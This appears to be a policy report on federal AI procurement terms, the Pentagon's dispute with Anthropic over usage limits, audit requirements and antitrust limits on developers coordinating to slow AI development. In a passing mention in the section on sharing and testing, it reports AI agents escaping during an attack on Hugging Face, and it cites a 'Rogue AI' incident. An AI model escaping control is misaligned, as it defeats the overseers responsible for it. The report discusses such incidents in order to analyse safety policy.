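Agencies often buy AI from a company that didn't develop the model. A flow-down duty requires the main contractor to put certain terms into its supplier contracts. GSA's March draft went further and made the contractor responsible for any company that "directly or indirectly" provided, operated or licensed the AI system. National Law Review pointed out that this included developers the contractor had no contract with.

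Suppose a contractor sells an agency a document-search tool that relies on a model hosted by its developer. If the developer replaces the model without warning, the contractor can't give the agency 30 days' notice. The final clause partly allows for this problem by giving the contractor five business days after the developer's own notice to tell the agency that a model is being retired. The Legal 500 advises contractors to write information-sharing duties into their supplier agreements, but a small reseller may struggle to get a leading developer to agree to them.

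The publisher of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, may not know that an agency is using it. Nvidia complained that the June draft would impose duties that such publishers couldn't meet because they never receive government data, which would exclude their models from federal contracts. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called the flow-down duties unworkable for open-weight developers. Palantir argued that it was "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for models it doesn't control.

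Nvidia answered that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this position. Under the final clause, duties flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is sensible for data security, because a company running a downloaded model on its own servers has the logs and can report an incident, while the publisher has nothing to report. Giving notice of changes is also easier, because a downloaded model stays the same until someone modifies or replaces it.

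Purchasing conditions work less well for safety evidence when the company running a model is not the one that published it. The company running the model may know nothing about how the publisher trained it or whether anyone tested it for dangerous capabilities. The publisher has that information but has no duty to share it.

The final clause's foreign-control rules also don't pass down to "fully open" models, whose publishers release the weights, code and training data. Models with only open weights don't get this exemption. This favors publishers that let outsiders examine more, although few agencies could search the training data for hidden problems themselves.

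### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how purchasing power can weaken a developer's precautions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for defense work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

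Anthropic argued that its model, Claude, was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. It also argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. The Pentagon's position has some force, because elected officials and their appointees answer for military decisions, and commanders need to know that their software will work when they use it.

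Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon respected its limits on the use of Claude. According to the order, the limits were purely contractual, and the company had no direct view of how the department used the model. Outsiders usually have the same problem when they try to check what developers do.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

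National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) compares the results:

| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a "supply chain risk" under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic qualify? | No, because it had enforced its limits in good faith | Yes, by 2 votes to 1, whatever its motive |
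| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond before the ban? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterward was enough |
| Result | The designation under this law was illegal | The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work |

The California court said the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor, but it objected to the wider penalties, which went far beyond ending a contract. The judge noted that Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

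The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters more for safety. The law it applied covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

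The same reasoning could apply to a developer that trains its model not to help with biological weapons, because that training also changes what the model will do. The Pentagon may never object to that safeguard, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. Developers that want defense contracts have a new reason to avoid restrictions that officials might oppose.

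On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

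In January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. GSA's March draft would have brought similar terms to purchases by civilian agencies. Hayes, Shirley and Timm (2026) note that GSA released it amid the attention that followed the order to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft did not go as far as the Pentagon's order, and GSA retreated from it in June.

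### FedRAMP and audits as a condition of purchase

The federal government already makes some technology companies undergo an outside assessment before it buys from them. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for cloud services. Outside assessors, usually paid by the cloud company, have traditionally tested a service against a published list of controls before agencies could use it.

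FedRAMP shows that companies will accept demanding checks to win government customers. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for use at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified information. But the process is often slow. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that AI companies had partnered with Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms so they could sell to agencies while awaiting their own accreditation. This got the models to agencies sooner, but assessors of a cloud platform learn little about the models running on it. They can determine who is able to read an agency's data, but not whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

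Incident reports that a company already files under FedRAMP can satisfy GSA's final clause if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets them at the same time. Contractors can also use FedRAMP, audit or certification documents as evidence that they chose their subcontractors carefully.

Agencies could go further and require an audit report for the most capable models that states the audit's AI Assurance Level. Once Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, a federal agency could require access to the full report, not just the public summary, as a condition of purchase. This would add little to the developer's costs because the audit would already exist.

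An audit requirement could also repeat FedRAMP's delays. With so few qualified auditors, agencies might wait months for a new model or buy an older one that had already been audited. Starting with the models that agencies use for sensitive work would be more practical. Congress has considered a narrower condition for the military. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

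### How much leverage a buyer has

The value of a contract roughly limits what a developer will do to keep it. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. That would be 20 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's threshold for a large developer, and 1 percent for a company with $10 billion.

The leading developers have much larger sources of money than government contracts. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, more than 800 times the most the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year. Money from investors isn't revenue, but it helps explain why the company could afford to lose the contract.

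Exclusion can cost a developer much more than the contract. Anthropic estimates that the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban while it heard the case and described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic, which has many other customers, kept its two limits despite this unusually severe pressure and still had a record stock listing, but a smaller company might have given in.

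Sellers also have leverage over the government. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned GSA that developers might not offer their most capable products through its contracts if the terms conflicted too much with their standard terms. Agencies could then buy through other routes with different conditions. GSA narrowed the clause after complaints like this, even though most of GSA's requests were for fairly ordinary data protection.

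A safety condition is most likely to work when it costs much less than the contract is worth. A developer earning $100 million a year from an agency could easily pay $1 million for an AAL-2 audit. It would be far less willing to delay a new model for six months if most of the lost sales were to other customers.

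## Competition law and market power

A developer would be much more willing to delay a model for six months if its rivals waited too, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. But competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Developers can share some safety work, but limits on the speed of development usually have to come from a government or from each company acting alone.

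### When joint action is unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has long read it as covering only unreasonable restraints, and the law firm Holland & Knight describes two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable. Courts condemn some agreements as illegal per se, without examining their effects, including price fixing, dividing up a market and plain limits on output. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

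The choice between the two usually decides the case. Holland & Knight doubts that even a very strong safety argument could rescue an agreement once a court treats it as a bare limit on output. Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses, and executives who join a cartel can go to prison.

Safety arguments have failed under the rule of reason as well. A society of American engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. Congress had chosen competition as its policy, so the engineers could not defend their rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

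AI developers who agreed to slow down would be making nearly the same claim. They would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. For example, if several developers adopted the same safety test for medical chatbots, a hospital could compare their products and the developers could compete on the results. A court could count that benefit under the rule of reason.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research and standard-setting from antitrust liability. Courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies, and those that notify the government in time, generally within 90 days of starting, owe only actual damages instead of triple damages. The protection for standards bodies doesn't cover the companies that take part in them. The act also generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's own separate research,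 so two developers could use it to study safeguards together but not to limit each other's training runs.

The European Union's rule against anticompetitive agreements, Article 101 of its founding treaty, specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The treaty exempts an agreement that promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Lawyer Stijn Huijts thinks Article 101 may allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards, as distinct from coordination that limits output or makes it harder for new companies to enter the market.

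### Sharing, testing and slowing

Suppose three developers meet after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If they exchange records of how the agents escaped and how to stop them, they make their products safer without limiting what anyone sells, and the legal risk is low. The American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. The risk rises if the records also reveal release dates, prices or plans for the next training run, because rivals could use those to coordinate.

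The developers might then agree on how to test for such behavior. This is ordinary standard-setting as long as each company decides for itself what to do with the result. It becomes much riskier if they also agree that nobody will release a model that fails. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed coordination that could come close to this. Holland & Knight says it might involve checkpoints, where a model with a certain ability would have to pass safety tests before a company developed it further or released it.

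A direct agreement to slow development, such as a cap on the computing power each company uses for training, would carry the most legal risk. Holland & Knight notes that a court would view such an agreement very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each developer sets its own schedule.

Incident data and test methods help outsiders verify what a developer has done, but they don't remove the developer's reason to race its competitors.

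### The waiver request

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support. He wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

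Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that developers didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, said the company had by then been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or stop development. Altman is probably right that such talks need no waiver, but joint limits on speed would need government help, as Amodei argues.

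Lawyer Evan Miller also thinks the waiver debate understates what companies can already do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he writes that several existing legal routes allow collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

Several parties opposed the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing on September 30, "No to the antitrust exemption", and said the companies should not write the regulations or collude any further. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants to make companies liable when agents they designed recklessly cause harm. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and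 Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

The opponents sometimes discussed different proposals. Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's waiver would cover only conversations. But antitrust lawyers worry most about conversations on how fast each company should develop its models, so even this narrower waiver could matter a great deal.

A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, though it was still a proposal in September. The exemption would protect the kind of cooperation that already carries the least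 legal risk.

### The class action

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow their development and that this reduces the value of a subscription. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

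The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to the complaint as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. Their public evidence is largely what executives posted on September 12. Altman agreed that developers should pace the frontier and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed Amodei's full plan. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the complaint also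 cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers said that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone.

The subscribers' suit looks weak. Publicly supporting the same idea is not a contract, and the subscribers would also have to show that unreleased models caused them a loss. The private safety talks could strengthen the case if the companies discussed schedules. Press coverage through September 21 reported no ruling and no response from the companies to the allegations. Even a weak suit can make developers' lawyers cautious, because their clients may have to hand over internal messages.

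### Why a rule can work where a promise fails

A simple game shows why the July statement could be true. Two developers each choose whether to wait for better safeguards or race ahead. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell gives the payoff to the developer making the choice.

| Choice | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If its rival waits, a developer gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by waiting. Each developer therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had waited. A promise to wait doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking it.

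Now suppose a rule penalizes racing. A checker detects a developer that races with probability d, and the developer then pays a penalty F, so racing costs it dF on average. Waiting together holds if

3 ≥ 4 − dF, or dF ≥ 1

Racing together stays stable as long as racing still pays more than waiting alone:

2 − dF > 0, or dF < 2

If dF is between 1 and 2, it is stable for both developers to wait and also for both to race, so each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose dF is 1.5 and a developer thinks its rival will wait with probability p. Its expected payoff is 3p from waiting and 4p + 2(1 − p) − 1.5 from racing, so waiting is better if p is more than one half. Once dF reaches 2, a developer gains nothing by racing, even if it is sure its rival will race.

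The required penalty depends on how well the checker can see:

| Chance of detection | Penalty that makes waiting together stable | Penalty that ends racing together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 |

If each unit is worth $100 million (also an invented figure), California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.01 units. That is far too small even if the state detects every breach, unless a court counts at least a hundred violations. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, the EU's usual maximum under the AI Act, would be 3 units for a company with $10 billion in revenue. That fine would make waiting together stable if the chance of detection were at least one in three, and would end racing together if it were at least two in three.

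Mistaken findings weaken the rule. Suppose the checker detects a violation with probability d, wrongly penalizes a developer that waited with probability f, and imposes a penalty of F. Developers will then wait together only if (d − f)F is at least 1. With detection at 50 percent, false alarms at 10 percent and a penalty of 2, it is only 0.8, so the government would have to raise the penalty to 2.5 or use a better test. Lawmakers therefore have a concrete reason to care about the wide confidence intervals in AI evaluations.

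The rule also has to cover every developer that could take customers from those who wait. If a third developer outside the rule did so, the value of waiting together might fall from 3 to 2 for the other two. If nothing else changed, dF would have to reach 2 before waiting together was stable. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments partly for this reason.

Rival developers could try to enforce an agreement themselves by inspecting one another and fining violators. But cartels use the same methods to stop members from cheating, so the better a private agreement worked, the more it would look like a cartel to a court. A public rule avoids this problem because each developer obeys the government without having to promise anything to its rivals.

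### Lawful ways to coordinate

| Route | What developers may do | Who supplies detection and penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | Slow down together, because the law requires it of each | A regulator and the courts | Legislators have to agree on a standard |
| Statutory safe harbor | Cooperate on the subjects the statute lists | Nobody, unless the statute adds them | It may protect more than safety |
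| Agency review letter | Carry out the plan they described to the agency | Nobody | Customers and state governments can still sue |
| Separate commitments | Each limit itself | Outside evaluators for detection; laws against broken or false promises for the penalty | A developer can change its commitment |

A legal mandate comes closest to solving the coordination problem, and companies are generally free to lobby for one together, as the plaintiffs in the class action accept. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A legal speed limit could require the same waiting period as a private pact, but legislators would have to justify it to voters.

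A "speed limit" still has to be defined in terms a checker can observe. A cap on training compute would be the easiest to verify, but developers could still speed up by using better methods. Capping the rate of progress would address the danger more directly, but it would raise the same dispute over baselines as Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

A safe harbor only removes a legal obstacle. In the game, two developers allowed to talk would still have a reason to race. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes requiring developers that claim the protection to publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have assessed the risks. That would help smaller companies that build on these models, but it doesn't address the incentive to race either.

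The United States already has one strong safe harbor, in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the same act the Pentagon had threatened to use against Anthropic. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains how it works:

1. The president starts the process for a voluntary agreement between companies.
2. Officials consult industry and other interested groups, normally in public meetings.
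3. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), must find that the agreement is necessary for national defense and that nothing less restrictive would do.
4. The government ordinarily publishes the agreement, and the attorney general reports on its effects every year.

This is more oversight than joint research ventures receive, in return for more protection. Trump has authorized it twice in his second term, to get companies to produce more munitions and nuclear fuel. He calls fears about AI a "hoax", so he is unlikely to use it to help AI companies slow down, though officials might accept an agreement on sharing information about threats.

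Antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts, so the poll is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. One expert noted that guidance is easier to change or withdraw than a statute, and another wanted the agencies to reply promptly. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A letter would suit a shared test or an incident database, but companies could not safely rely on one for a slowdown, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

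Informal approval from officials doesn't make companies immune from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would not have been immune even if government employees had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House Accord therefore doesn't by itself protect its signatories from antitrust suits. But its promises of internal controls and outside auditors carry little antitrust risk, because they don't limit what anyone sells.

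Developers can already make separate commitments. Anthropic delayed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to a company slowing down alone. A developer has to be careful about announcing that it will wait only if others do, because the FTC has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted. An unconditional promise is legally safer, but the developer gets the worst payoff in the game if its rivals do not wait.

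Embedded evaluators can reduce that exposure a little by publicly confirming that each developer is keeping its own promise, but they don't penalize a developer that breaks it. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Senator Richard Blumenthal made a similar objection to the White House's "morally binding" pledge, which companies could simply stop feeling bound by. California's SB 53 turns a published commitment into a legal duty, but the developer can revise the commitment, and the penalty is small. Raising the penalty would strengthen separate commitments more than a waiver would.

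### What the rules cost

An audit costs roughly the same for large and small developers, so it is a greater burden on small ones. The table below compares two annual amounts from earlier estimates: $1 million, the low end for an AAL-2 audit, and $200 million, the average that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation capacity.

| Developer's annual revenue | $1 million audit | $200 million program |
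|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 20 times its revenue |
| $500 million | 0.2% | 40% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 2% |

For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for heavier duties in California and Illinois, an audit is a minor expense. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would notice it, but if it trains frontier models, it already needs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training run. The claim that a yearly audit would keep new companies out of the market is therefore weak. It would be much stronger if lawmakers or customers treated the largest developers' evaluation programs as the minimum standard.

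The delay from an audit may hurt a developer more than the fee. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate from Mozilla that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors. Waiting 20 business days for an evaluation before release would use up nearly a quarter of that lead. A small developer might wait longer, because the largest companies have already engaged many of the few qualified evaluators. If a law required an audit before release, a company that couldn't find an auditor couldn't sell its model. A public body could prevent this by reserving some of the auditors' time for new entrants.

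Exemptions for small firms lower their costs, but a company with little revenue could still train a dangerous model. A better arrangement would apply the safety duty to any model above the capability threshold and pay for small developers' audits from a common fund. This would cost the fund relatively little, because few small companies train such models.

Lawfare reports that Amodei also wants to reduce the hurdles for young AI companies that are not at the frontier. This only partly answers the charge that he wants to protect Anthropic, because those companies are not its closest rivals.

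### Open-weight developers

The publisher of an open-weight model can't keep a filter on it, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filter. This matters under any rule that combines a model's capability with its safeguards. With the invented inputs used earlier to derive a threshold, a developer could release a model with an uplift of 51 if its safeguards blocked nine attempts in ten, but an open-weight publisher could go no higher than 6. Open-weight publishers also can't recall a model or monitor how people use it.

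The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* treats restrictions on open-source models as part of a plan to shut out competitors. It compares regulatory capture to makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. The comparison is partly fair, because open-weight models put pressure on the prices of closed ones and a strict rule would remove some of it. But a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original and carries the same risks, whereas a model whose filter anyone can remove may be more dangerous than the same model with a filter that users can't remove.

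A rule can treat open-weight developers unfairly by requiring a "monitored service" or "a verified shutdown system", which excludes them whatever their models can do. A limit on added risk would let them publish weak models freely and stop them only when the model itself was dangerous. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model without asking for access, so the publisher's evidence is easier to check.

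### Who writes the standard

The large developers know most about testing frontier models, so a committee that writes safety standards will want their help. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) shows how companies can use a vote on standards to keep out a competing product. A private association wrote the fire-safety code for electrical wiring, which many American governments adopted as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. The country's largest maker of steel conduit, together with other steel interests, recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

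A plastic conduit maker sued, and the jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages, which were then tripled under antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected the steel company's defense that it had been trying to influence governments. Companies have antitrust immunity when they lobby a legislature together, but members of a private standards body who have an economic interest in restraining competition don't get that immunity when they write its standards. The steel company claimed to be worried about safety, and plastic conduit may well have had risks, but the company lost because it had packed the meeting instead of persuading the committee.

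AI standards have a similar weakness. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that cheaper rivals are also putting commercial pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would be accused of wanting to lock in Anthropic's dominance. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms have worried that an antitrust waiver would have this effect.

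Outsiders can read the rule Amodei supports, but they cannot measure his motives. A standard that describes what the largest developers already do deserves more suspicion than one that specifies a danger and a way to measure it. A committee can limit how many votes any group of companies holds, publish its reasons, and let an excluded company use another test to show that its model is safe. California's November proposals reduce the problem by having the state write the standards, although the developers will almost certainly offer drafts.

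### Antitrust and consumer remedies as audits

Competition authorities sometimes obtain the kind of access that safety evaluators have to negotiate for. In the American government's case against Microsoft, for example, the final judgment of 2002 set up a technical committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one, the government chose another, and those two chose the third. They worked on Microsoft's premises at its expense, and could examine its source code and interview its staff.

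The committee under the Microsoft judgment was an embedded evaluator backed by a court order. A judge could give a safety monitor the same rights, for instance as part of an order in California's case against OpenAI. However, the judgment barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in court. A safety monitor would be much more useful if the court could rely on its findings and the public could read a version of its report.

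Merger conditions can also create monitors. When the European Commission allowed Google to buy the fitness-tracker company Fitbit in 2020, it required a trustee with access to Google's records, staff and technical information. But conditions have to address the harm the merger might do to competition. If a leading developer bought an independent evaluator, an authority could require the evaluator to keep serving rivals and to keep their secrets, with a trustee to check. The authority would have much more trouble justifying a requirement to test for biological weapons risk, unless the merger itself increased that risk.

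Enforcement against deceptive claims is better suited to safety audits. The FTC can sue a company that misleads its customers. If a developer advertised that outsiders had tested every model before release and its records showed otherwise, the agency wouldn't have to prove that any model was dangerous. It could settle on condition that the company undergo regular outside assessments. Vague advertising would again be safer for the company than a specific promise.

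A 2012 privacy settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively during a period ending in early 2017, although Facebook already knew by then that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and the FTC required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers said. An order for AI audits should start with the 2019 terms.

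The FTC's industry-wide investigation of AI developers could lead to such an order. The agency can act against both unfair methods of competition and deceptive practices, so it could ask developers what they told one another about slowing down and what they told customers about safety. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders may not learn exactly what this one covers until the agency settles, sues or closes it. An order would give assessors more security than they have now, because FTC orders commonly last 20 years, while Apollo's current agreement with OpenAI lasts four months.
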